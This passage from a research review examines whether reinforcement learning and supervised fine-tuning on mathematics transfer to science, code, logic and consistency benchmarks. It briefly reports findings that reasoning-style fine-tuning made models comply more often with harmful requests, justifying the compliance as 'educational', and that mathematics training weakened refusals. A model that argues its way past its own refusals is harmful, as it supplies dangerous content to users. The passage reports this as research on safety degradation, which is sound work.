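Hu and colleagues' controlled runs on a small model gave a similar result. The copy trained only on mathematics gained 3.13 points in mathematics and lost 1.81 outside it. It improved at code, so the loss came from the knowledge-intensive tests. The gap between gains inside and outside the domain widened during training, then levelled off. Oddly, training on knowledge-intensive questions made the model better at mathematics and worse at the knowledge-intensive tests themselves. They explain this by the form of the reasoning, since mathematics and code both require a fixed sequence of exact steps, while legal and medical questions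 may have little in common.

That explanation is plausible, but some of the evidence for it is weak. One of the 18 models, trained on financial questions, fell from 3.26 to 1.28 percent on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score about 33 percent, so neither score is a good measure of medical knowledge, and the drop is weak evidence about transfer.

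The starting model probably explains part of the disagreement with Huan and colleagues. They began with a base model that had not yet learned to present an answer or reason at length. Hu and colleagues began most of their controlled runs with a small model that had already learned both through distillation from DeepSeek-R1. When they switched to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which was not distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on mathematics gave a small but statistically significant gain of 1.41 points outside the domain.

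Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) divided tasks into narrower categories in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Their data set, Guru, covers mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, simulation (such as predicting a program's output) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested each model on all six.

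Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training in almost any domain, while scores in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on those tasks. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this reflects the models' original training text, which is full of mathematics, code and science. On this view, reinforcement learning in any domain helps a model use what it already knows but can't make up for knowledge it lacks. Scores also rose less on harder tests than on easier ones in the same subject. If anything, these results overstate transfer, because Cheng and colleagues kept the version of each model with the highest average score across the tests, including those outside its training domain.

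The difficulty of the training problems mattered as well as their subject. When Cheng and colleagues trained the 7B model only on harder mathematics problems, it scored 21.7 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8 percent after training on a mixture of difficulties. But on HumanEval, an easy programming test, it scored 73.1 percent, compared with 82.3 percent after the mixed training. Reinforcement learning can therefore damage skills outside the training domain too, if the training data are narrow enough.

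Results on logic puzzles make it hard to tell what has transferred. On a test of "zebra puzzles", in which a solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics by another group scored 0.54 percent, while the 32B model trained on all of Guru scored 45.21. These scores suggest that nothing transferred from mathematics to logic, but *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports gains on a similar test. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 0.27 to 21.46 percent after training on mathematics, and to 31.24 after training on code. The instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 31.50 with no reinforcement learning, so most of the apparent gain in logic may have come from learning how to set out an answer. Li, Pan and colleagues also warn that a mismatch between the prompt templates used in training and testing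 can severely lower a model's scores.

The results on code also conflict with those of Hu and colleagues. Training on one mathematics data set raised the HumanEval score from 70.12 to 82.00 percent but lowered the score on another programming test, MBPP, from 64.80 to 39.20 percent. Training on Countdown, a number game much like GeneralPoints, cut the HumanEval score to 23.78 percent, but the instruction-tuned model lost only 3 points after the same training. Even with the same algorithm, the effect of mathematics training on code seems to depend on the problems and the starting model.

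### Training for longer, on better examples

Huan and colleagues gave their SFT models relatively little training. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment, training the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with solutions written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data (one epoch), they found the same pattern as Huan and colleagues. The model had improved a lot at mathematics and only a little at other reasoning, and had got worse at following instructions.

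Training then continued for eight epochs. On most tests outside the training domain, scores dipped, then recovered and ended above the base model's. Early in training, when scores dipped, the model wrote very long answers that kept returning to unproductive approaches, as if it had learned to imitate careful reasoning before learning to do it. As scores recovered, its answers became shorter and more accurate.

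Ren and colleagues tested whether repeating examples mattered or only the total amount of training. They trained one model on 2,500 examples eight times and another on 20,000 examples once, with the same number of updates of the same size. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the model trained on repeated examples scored 59.9 percent. The model trained on a single pass scored 46.8 percent, only slightly above the base model's 44.1 percent. Overtraining became pronounced only when they combined 16 epochs with a high learning rate that never decreased.

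The content of the examples mattered at least as much. Ren and colleagues trained the model on four data sets of the same size:

| Training examples | MATH-500 | Code (LiveCodeBench) | Science (GPQA) | Instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning and solution | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, solution only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
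| Mathematics, short human-written solutions | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Countdown, long reasoning and solution | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training on the human-written solutions, which were of mixed quality and often skipped steps, made the model worse at everything in the table, including mathematics. Anyone who tested SFT only on these solutions would have concluded that it harms general skills. The Countdown result in the last row is the most surprising, because the task requires only elementary arithmetic. Training on examples of someone trying combinations, checking them and backtracking still raised the model's science score by almost 9 points. The model seems to have learned a way of working that it could use on other tasks.

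The gains depended on a capable starting model. Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained less from the same mathematics data, and one with 1.7 billion gained almost nothing or got worse. The smallest model kept writing long answers without becoming more accurate.

The gain on science questions gives some idea of how transferred accuracy can improve consistency. Suppose the model scored equally well on a reworded copy of GPQA. At 44.1 percent accuracy, it might answer no question correctly in both versions. At 63.3 percent, it would have to answer at least 26.6 percent correctly in both, but it could still get nearly three quarters of the questions right in only one version.

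SFT with long reasoning also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested three base models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse, and all three complied substantially more often after this training. SFT on the same problems and solutions without the long reasoning increased compliance much less, so the reasoning style was probably responsible rather than the mathematics. In a typical case, the base model refused at once, while the trained model gave a warning, reasoned that the information was for educational purposes, and then supplied it. Ren and colleagues found such self-justification in 67.3 percent of responses after training with long reasoning, 31.0 percent after training without it, and 6.3 percent from the base model. They suggest that the model had learned to look for ways around obstacles, including its own refusals.

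This test comes closer to moral judgment than any other in these studies. It shows that training on mathematics can change what a model is willing to do, even though no training example dealt with the subject.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same base model and problems, with the same number of updates. SFT did better than GRPO on all five mathematics and reasoning tests, and results on general skills were mixed. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT is better overall. The two runs used different amounts of computation, and GRPO is sensitive to its settings. The SFT model also had a strong teacher, Qwen3-32B, which Alibaba had trained partly by reinforcement learning.

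### Giving both methods the same data

In a standard comparison, the reinforcement learning model trains on many attempts at each problem, while the SFT model trains on one solution. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and tested it on twelve general reasoning tests. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

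They first varied the source of the SFT examples while keeping one correct solution per problem. One set of solutions came from the stronger Qwen3-14B, and the other came from the model they had just trained by reinforcement learning. Both sets improved mathematics performance about as much as reinforcement learning did, but neither matched it on the general tests. The reinforcement learning model's solutions worked better than Qwen3-14B's, and a mixture with 30 percent from Qwen3-14B worked better still.

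Hou and colleagues publish scores for five of the general tests in their main comparison. Reinforcement learning averages 43.4 on these tests, and SFT on the solutions from Qwen3-14B averages 31.6. SFT on solutions from the reinforcement learning model averages 37.8, which closes about half of the gap, and the mixture averages 39.4, which closes about two thirds of it.

The remaining difference comes from one test, MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The model trained on solutions from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1 percent on it, far below the roughly 10 percent expected from guessing, and the base model scored only 9.2 percent. On the other four tests, the mixture averages 43.9, slightly above the 42.9 for reinforcement learning. Here again, much of the advantage of reinforcement learning may come from giving answers that a program can read.

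Next they varied the number of SFT examples. During reinforcement learning the model had produced eight attempts per problem, and about 39,000 attempts in total were correct. SFT on the same number of correct solutions came close to reinforcement learning on the general tests. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match the total number, made the two equal. To explain why incorrect attempts could help, Hou and colleagues point out that a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. With the full number of examples, 90 percent from the reinforcement learning model and 10 percent from Qwen3-14B, SFT did better than reinforcement learning.

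Hou and colleagues think the larger data sets helped because they included rare methods. They had another model label the method used in each solution and found 138 methods, most of them uncommon. Models trained on more solutions per problem used the rare methods more often in the general tests and answered more questions correctly with them.

They also prove a version of this for a simple model with a single attention layer. Suppose every training problem has K correct methods, and the SFT examples mostly use one of them. SFT and reinforcement learning both reach high accuracy on problems like those in training. The test uses problems that only one of the K methods can solve. Reinforcement learning succeeds whichever method that is, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/K³. SFT does equally well if at least 1/log K of its examples used that method, but it succeeds at most half the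 time if the share was 1/K or less.

The proof favours reinforcement learning by assuming that training credits every correct method in exact proportion to its probability, starting from a model with no preference among them. A real model has strong preferences and learns only from the answers it samples. In Chaudhry's experiments, described earlier, training made attempts agree more often without widening the range of problems the model could solve, which doesn't look like an even spread over all possible methods.

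A more basic limit is that Hou and colleagues' best SFT data came mostly from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning. They show that SFT can pass on what reinforcement learning has produced, and a little more, but not that a developer could have done without reinforcement learning.

*ROSS* (2026) fine-tuned a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a selection of its own attempts at mathematics problems. The model improved on all three tests outside mathematics that the paper reports, two of code and one of instruction following. Ordinary SFT on its successful attempts produced larger gains on all three. For skills outside the training domain, training on examples that resemble the model's own writing seems to matter more than using reinforcement learning.

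### How much of the difference is the algorithm

Most of the difference between SFT and RL in the early studies came from the data and the length of training. Ren and colleagues kept the standard SFT objective and could turn losses outside the training domain into gains by training for longer. Training on poor solutions had the opposite effect. Hou and colleagues closed the gap between SFT and RL by changing only the source and number of examples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also suggests that unfavourable training conditions may explain why SFT sometimes generalizes poorly. For models that also take images as input, *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) proposes filtering the SFT data to narrow the gap.

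*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) takes the opposite view and attributes the memorization to the SFT objective itself, citing Chu and colleagues' finding that it also occurred when they trained on solutions containing errors. But this finding shows only that adding errors didn't prevent memorization. It doesn't show whether the better or more varied solutions used in later studies would have done so.

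The paper has a stronger argument in the mathematics of the objective. SFT maximizes log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the example answer, and

gradient of log p = (1/p) × gradient of p

SFT therefore behaves like reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p for reproducing an example, where p is the probability the model gave it. An answer with a probability of 0.5 gets a weight of 2, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, so the examples the model was least likely to write get the most weight. The paper cites an experiment in which other researchers cancelled the 1/p factor. Ordinary SFT lowered the AIME 2024 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 6.68 to 2.48 percent, while SFT without the factor raised it to 8.56 percent. These are mathematics scores, so they don't directly show what happens in other domains.

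The same formula suggests why the source of the data matters. SFT on solutions by another model or a person often forces large changes, because those solutions are improbable under the model being trained. Training on the model's own solutions changes it less, because they are already fairly probable. The effects of the algorithm and the data are hard to separate, because reinforcement learning always trains on the model's own answers and also supplies several solutions to each problem without separate data collection. A developer with a weak teacher or little time for tuning will probably still get better transfer from reinforcement learning, even if its objective does not inherently generalize better.

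Accuracy outside the training domain also seems to depend less on the training method than on the subject. With either method, a capable base model trained on mathematics can get better at science and code. There is much less evidence for law, medicine and finance, and it is mostly negative and comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning on small models.

In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) tested how much reinforcement learning adds once SFT has gone well. They built 1,877 synthetic problems about diagnosing failed AI training runs, which a program could grade. SFT on 1,200 correct examples nearly solved them. A further 60 steps of GRPO made no detectable difference on problems of the same kind and added 0.33 points on an unfamiliar kind, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.68. The errors remaining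 after SFT were mostly identical from one attempt to the next, which probably left GRPO little to learn from.

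## How a training update reaches unrelated questions

Training on mathematics changes the same weights that a model uses for every other question, so it can affect answers about law, the weather or ethics. The accuracy studies show that these side effects help in some places and hurt in others, with no clear rule for which. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose a rule in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. (They are a different group from the Cheng and colleagues who built the Guru data set.) On their account, a model first picks a strategy for a question, such as algebra or trying every case, and then carries it out. RLVR changes which strategies the model picks, and the change spreads to other questions that the model treats as similar.

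### Picking a strategy

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on about 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' data set. They then sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from the trained model to each of 240 questions in mathematics, code and graduate-level science. Another language model described the strategy in each response and grouped matching strategies. During the grouping, it was not shown which model had written a response or whether the answer was correct. Responses that differed only in notation or arithmetic counted as the same strategy.

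The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 (a drop of 0.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.78). One programming task was to find the smallest difference between two numbers whose positions in a list are at least a given distance apart. The base model used a binary search in 8 of its 16 responses, compared all pairs in 6, and used a third method in 2. The trained model used the binary search all 16 times. At those frequencies, the chance that two attempts use the same strategy rose from 41 to 100 percent.

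Training sometimes made the model's choice of method more varied instead. One question was about finding nearby patterns in a text. In all 16 responses, the base model compared every pair of positions. The trained model did this in 5 responses and used a binary search in 11, so the chance that two responses used the same method fell from 100 to 57 percent.

Overall, 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the 16 base responses to the same question. Training may not have created those strategies. If the base model uses a strategy 5 percent of the time, there is a 44 percent chance that none of its 16 responses will show it.

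Comparisons of individual tokens support this account but don't prove it. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared the base and trained models' next-token probabilities at each position in the trained models' responses to AIME problems. The probabilities were almost identical at more than 83 percent of positions under one RLVR recipe and more than 98 percent under another. SFT changed far more positions. On average, the differences were largest near the start of a response, where a model chooses an approach. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered the gain in accuracy. However, some of those tokens may have corrected a single step rather than changed the strategy.

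### The same problems, two models

Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google, on the same mathematics problems with the same settings. They tested both models on 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, and on 8 of them the models' scores moved in opposite directions. The table shows some of the scores before and after training, in percent.

| Test | Qwen3-14B-Base | Gemma-3-12B-IT |
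|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 → 63.5 | 76.5 → 68.1 |
| Calling software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Reading comprehension (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |
| Refusal accuracy (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 → 66.3 | 77.1 → 75.9 |

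The training data alone therefore can't determine how a model changes on other tasks. But besides preferring different strategies, the two models had different prior training, since Gemma had already learned to follow instructions and Qwen was a base model. Gemma also gained much less in mathematics. Two of the eight reversals, on a coding test and a medical test, involve a change of less than one point in at least one model.

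An average can hide these changes. Qwen's mean score on CoQA, MC-TACO, instruction following and spotting made-up information rose by more than 10 points. Without CoQA, the mean was 50.7 both before and after training. The base model's very low CoQA score suggests that it struggled with the expected answer format.

In the ToolUse test, a habit from training spread to a task where it caused an error. One prompt asks for five facts about axolotls, and the correct response is a single call to a software tool. Qwen made that call before training. After training, it made the same call but then simulated the rest of the exchange and repeated the call, so its response was marked wrong.

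Qwen's refusal accuracy also fell by 7.7 points, which suggests that reinforcement learning on mathematics can weaken refusals. Ren and colleagues found a larger effect from SFT.

### Which strategies survive

To explain how a preference spreads, Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which

p(strategy and answer) = p(strategy) × p(answer, given the strategy)

for each question. The simplified model represents a question as a list of numbers, its features, and scores each strategy by a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights. Raising a strategy's score on a training question also raises its score on a new question if the features of the two overlap. If a new question overlaps with none of the training questions, the model's preferences among strategies for it do not change at all.

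For each new question, every strategy receives a total: the sum of that question's overlaps with all the training questions the strategy can solve. Let S be the set of strategies with the highest total, M the set that would work on the new question, and p the model's preferences before training. Cheng and colleagues prove that, at the end of training,

new probability of a strategy in S = p(strategy) / p(S)

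chance of picking a valid strategy = p(S and M) / p(S)

The update removes strategies outside S and keeps the relative proportions of those inside it. Whether this helps depends on M, which does not affect the choice of S.

In an example with invented numbers, a model picks strategy A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2 before training. Training favours A and B, so S contains those two and p(S) is 0.8. Afterwards the model picks A with probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and B with 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

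| Strategies that work on the new question | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| B and C | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| C only | 0.20 | 0 |

Before training, the chance that two attempts pick the same strategy was 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. After training, it is 0.625² + 0.375² ≈ 0.53, regardless of which strategies work. Repeated attempts therefore agree more often in all three rows, but success rises only in the first. Because greater consistency can come with less success, a user who saw only the agreement could not tell whether success had risen or fallen.

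Training can also reduce agreement. If a model picked A 90 percent of the time and B and C 5 percent each, and training favoured B and C equally but not A, the chance that two attempts match would fall from 0.815 to 0.5. This calculation applies only to repeated attempts at one question. When a model answers two linked questions, such as the chance of rain and the chance of no rain, it picks a strategy for each. Those picks become more alike only if training favours the same strategies for both.

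Cheng and colleagues found a real case similar to the last row of the table in a copy of Qwen they had trained on both code and mathematics. One programming problem asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and one of its correct programs sorted the list first. The trained copy failed all 1,024 attempts because every program it wrote was too slow. Training raised average accuracy on the benchmark containing this problem from 19.7 to 31.6 percent, but reduced the number of problems solved at least once from 238 to 228 out of 377. Those 228 include 12 that the base model had never solved.

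### What the theorem leaves out

The proof assumes that features don't change during training and that the training questions share no features. It also works under the weaker condition that no question's features are a combination of the others'. Real training changes the features, and real mathematics problems resemble one another. The simplified model also has a fixed list of strategies, so it can't describe a language model that develops a new one. The formula gives the chance of picking a valid strategy, which equals the chance of success only if the language model carries out every valid strategy correctly.

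Two strategies can both belong to S only if their totals tie exactly, which is unlikely across 48,000 varied problems unless the two solve the same ones. Taken literally, then, the theorem would usually leave one strategy per question, but the trained Qwen still used 2.66 on average. Training stops well short of the limit, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

The result also depends on a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the proof, this penalty shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. According to Cheng and colleagues, with no penalty the model would settle on whichever valid strategies it was most likely to use at the start. Repeated attempts would then agree even more.

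Cheng and colleagues have not measured S or the feature overlaps in a real model. The opposite results for Qwen and Gemma are compatible with their theorem, but so is almost any mixture of gains and losses. To predict the effect on moral questions, we would first need to know whether those questions share features with mathematics inside the model, and which strategies work on them. If a question has no right answer, it isn't clear what a valid strategy would be, although agreement could still rise.

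A learned preference can also fail on problems much closer to the training problems. In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on puzzles that give a short program and its output and ask for two inputs that would produce that output. On new programs of similar difficulty, the model worked backwards from the output in 85 percent of its responses and got about 90 percent of the answers right. On three harder sets, it worked backwards less than half the time and often tried every possible input until it ran out of space. Accuracy fell to 6 percent on the set where inputs and outputs differed in length.

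Adding puzzles with exactly one solution to the training made the model work backwards almost twice as often on the harder sets. This was unexpected, because these puzzles look less like the test, which asks for several solutions. A developer therefore can't easily tell from looking at training problems which questions they will affect.

### When examples set the strategy

Cheng and colleagues prove a corresponding theorem for SFT. Each training problem counts only towards the strategy in its example solution, and after SFT a strategy survives on a new question only if it has the highest total.

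In the invented example, suppose that A and B both solve the training problems but every example solution uses B. After SFT, the model would pick B every time, even though it originally picked A more often. Its attempts would therefore agree on the strategy more often than after reinforcement learning. The model would solve every new question where B works and no others.

The theorem fits the poor results of SFT outside mathematics, where Qwen's scores fell on 10 of the 14 tests and Gemma's on all 14. Both learned from solutions by Qwen3-32B, which probably wrote more like the smaller Qwen model than like Gemma. But some scores fell too far for a change of strategy to be the likely cause. Both SFT models scored 0.0 percent on the yes-or-no test HaluEval, far below chance, much like the SFT model of Huan and colleagues. Both also scored 0.0 on a science test that limited responses to 4,096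 tokens, and a model trained to write long reasoning could easily reach that limit before answering.

SFT can cause errors even when every training example is correct. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* for a simple classifier that can word each answer in several ways, such as "4", "four" or "The answer is 4". Suppose the training examples nearly always use the same wording for one answer but vary the wording of the other. SFT raises the score of the repeated wording, enough on some questions that it outscores every wording of the correct answer. Reinforcement learning rewards all correct wordings equally, so a classifier that starts with no preference among them never develops one. The proof uses exact averages over the possible answers, whereas reinforcement learning in practice estimates them from samples.

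### Staying close to the original model

Reinforcement learning also tends to change a model less overall than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either GRPO or SFT, with no penalty for drift. As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on six unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly the same, while the SFT models' scores fell, most sharply after training on mathematics.

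Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of this loss was the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task. They studied this relationship most closely in a small network that could lose its ability to recognise clothing as it learned to label digits as odd or even. The divergence accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in that network and 71 percent in the language models.

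They then used SFT to train the small network on the correct labels that would change it least. It forgot even less than under reinforcement learning, so the advantage came from staying close to the original network, not from the algorithm. Training the language model only on its own correct answers preserved old skills about as well as GRPO. The important factor was on-policy training, which means learning from answers the model currently gives.

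Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning ends at the fully correct model closest to the starting one. On a single question, that model drops the wrong answers and keeps the right ones in their old proportions, much as in Cheng and colleagues' theorem. The two groups disagree about training with no drift penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues expect the old proportions to survive, but their proof assumes that each training step reaches an exact or nearly exact optimum, which ordinary gradient training doesn't do.

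Later work found exceptions to the link between divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that more divergence went with more forgetting on one data set, but often with less forgetting of instruction following on another. Each correlation rests on only six models. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught five tasks in turn to a model that reads images and text. With GRPO, the model's accuracy averaged 59.3 percent just after it learned each task and 48.5 percent at the end of the sequence. With SFT, accuracy fell further, from 62.8 to 40.3 percent. Luo and colleagues point out that, unless the old and new tasks are similar, the quantity to limit is how far the model moves on the old questions rather than on the new task.

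A model that changes little during training keeps its faults as well as its skills. If its forecasts contradict each other before training on mathematics, and training hardly changes them, most of the contradictions will remain. Shenfeld and colleagues did not test this directly, and average scores could have stayed steady because equal numbers of gains and losses cancelled out. They also compared how the models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a measure on which 1 means no change in how the paragraphs relate to one another. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, so reinforcement learning had done little to reorganise unrelated material.

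A formula from Luo and colleagues shows how far this argument can go. For any score between 0 and 1,

change in average score ≤ √(H × D / 2)

where H is the number of tokens in the answer and D is the average divergence per token on the questions being scored. Take D = 0.02, close to what Huan and colleagues measured on instruction-following prompts after reinforcement learning. Two linked questions with one-token answers have H = 2, so the rate of contradiction can change by at most 14 points. A model that contradicted itself on 30 percent of such pairs would still do so on at least 16 percent.

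With 100 tokens of reasoning and the same divergence per token, the limit reaches 1 and rules nothing out. Small changes can add up over a long response, especially if an early one leads the model to a different strategy. A model trained on mathematics should therefore keep most of its old inconsistencies on unrelated questions when it answers immediately. If it reasons first, it may lose them or gain new ones.

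## Do models answer reworded questions of logic and fact the same way?

Questions of logic and everyday fact have right answers, as mathematics does, but fall outside competition mathematics and code, so they are the nearest place to look for transfer. Training may have rewarded correct answers to some of them, though, because training sets such as Guru include logic puzzles.

The available tests compare released models with each other, or one model at different reasoning settings. None measures a model before and after RLVR, so they give better evidence about the effects of extra reasoning than about the effects of training.

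### Plain paraphrases

The simplest test is to change only the wording of a question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test with nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions on science, common sense, reading comprehension and academic subjects. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote five paraphrases of each question, and 34 models answered them. Scores fell significantly, as they do when researchers paraphrase mathematics problems, but the ranking of the models stayed much the same. These results are mainly of historical interest, because the models date from 2024 or earlier and none is a reasoning model.

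A steady score under paraphrase isn't always a good sign. Four of the weakest models had identical scores on all six benchmarks, between 22 and 27 percent, so they probably picked the same option number every time. Because Lunardi and colleagues kept the options in their original order, a model that did this would be perfectly consistent across paraphrases.

### Five versions of one question

Gu and Chen changed the logical form of questions as well as the wording. Their benchmark, CRTBench (2026), has 350 families of questions, 50 in each of seven categories. Each family has a base question and four reformulations of it. One family starts with the rule that the ground is wet if it is raining, and the fact that it is raining.

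| Version | Right answer | Question or change |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Yes | "Is the ground wet?" |
| Contrapositive | Yes | The rule becomes "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining" |
| Double negation | Yes | "Is it NOT the case that the ground is NOT wet?" |
| Negation flip | No | "Is the ground not wet?" |
| Passive voice | Yes | "Is the ground made wet?" |

Other families apply De Morgan's laws, which turn "not (A or B)" into "not A and not B", or rewrite quantifiers (the words "all", "some" and "no"), for example by turning "all A are B" into "no A is not B". The model must answer "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined", and a family counts as consistent only if all five answers are right.

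| Model | Base question right | All five right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

The best result came from o4-mini, an older OpenAI model built for reasoning. It differs from the other models in many ways, so we can't tell from its lead which part of its training helped.

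The score counts consistently wrong answers as failures, but this makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. The model can be consistently wrong on a family only if it gets the base question wrong, which happened only four times. If Gu and Chen had counted agreement alone, its score would have risen from 60.3 to at most 61.4 percent, so nearly all its failures are disagreements between versions.

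They also asked each question only once, with randomness turned off for every model except o4-mini, which doesn't have that option. The results therefore don't show whether a model was close to giving a different answer.

GPT-5.4-mini had more trouble with changes in logic than with changes in wording. Without reasoning, it scored 98.7 percent on the passive versions, 84.6 percent on double negations and 72.4 percent on contrapositives. The last score may not reflect a specific difficulty with contrapositives, because that group is a mixture. For example, the "contrapositive" of the question about whether cats are mammals is "If someone claimed cats are not mammals, would that claim be incorrect?", which is closer to a double negation.

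### What extra reasoning changed

Setting GPT-5.4-mini's built-in reasoning to high effort raised its family score by 25 points. Prompting it to think step by step raised the score by only 1.4 points, which could be chance. This is weak evidence that training matters, because developers train models to use the built-in reasoning mode. But Gu and Chen don't report how much text the model wrote in each case, so the larger gain may have come from longer reasoning.

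The larger GPT-5.4 passed 303 of the 350 families with reasoning and 303 without it, but the two sets of families were not identical. The table shows the share of families it passed in each category.

| Category | No reasoning | High reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nested negation | 50% | 94% |
| Conditional fallacies | 84% | 98% |
| Propositional logic | 86% | 100% |
| Syllogisms | 94% | 94% |
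| De Morgan's laws | 100% | 100% |
| Multi-hop inference | 100% | 100% |
| Quantifiers | 92% | 20% |

Reasoning helped most with stacked negatives, which a model can work through one at a time. The overall score, excluding the quantifier families, rose from 85.7 to 97.7 percent.

All the new errors on the quantifier questions were answers of "cannot be determined". GPT-5.4 gave that answer to 5 of the 250 questions without reasoning and to 119 with high reasoning effort. All 119 were wrong according to the answer key, and the other 131 answers were right. So with high reasoning effort, the model never answered yes to one version of a question and no to an equivalent version, but it did give a definite answer to some versions and "cannot be determined" to others.

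Some of those 119 answers might be defensible. Suppose a question says that all unicorns are white and asks whether some unicorns are white. Traditional Aristotelian logic takes "all A are B" to imply that at least one A exists, so the answer is yes. In modern predicate logic, "all A are B" is true even if there are no As, so the answer can't be determined. A model that reasons for longer is more likely to notice this. Gu and Chen reviewed their answer key by hand, but they print no example of a quantifier family, so readers can't check how many questions depend on this point.

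Their counts show that the existence question can't be the whole explanation. GPT-5.4 answered "cannot be determined" to 24 of the 50 base questions and 38 of the 50 double negations. A statement and its double negation are equivalent under either reading, so the model must have treated the two differently in at least 14 families. The existence question might explain why the model hedged at all, but not why it hedged on only one of the two versions.

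The same counts conflict with the scores for individual transformations. Gu and Chen define these scores as the share of families in which the model got both the base question and the reformulation right. With 38 double negations wrong, GPT-5.4 could have scored at most 89.1 percent on that transformation, yet they report 95.4 percent, up from 93.1 without reasoning. The reported figure makes sense if two matching wrong answers also count as a success. On that reading, extra reasoning made GPT-5.4's answers to base questions and their double negations match slightly more often, even though it gave many more wrong answers to quantifier questions.

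Gu and Chen ask whether reinforcement learning caused the hedging, which a comparison of reasoning settings can't show.

### Comparisons asked both ways round

Most CRTBench questions supply the facts a model needs. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead tested facts the model has to recall. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Does Lota, Chile have larger area than Buffalo, New York?" and the same question with the places swapped. The correct answer is yes for exactly one question in each pair. The pairs cover mostly obscure films, books, historical figures and places.

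Each model answered every question ten times. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as contradictory only if it met three conditions:

- The share of right answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- Across all questions of that type, the model's share of yes answers was at least 5 points away from one half.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against that leaning.

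The count therefore includes models that tend to give the same answer to both questions, whether yes or no, but leaves out most random slips. In one case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared latitudes and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it incorrectly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts, often on the grounds that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents.

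| Model | Reasoning model or mode | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | No | 7.42% |
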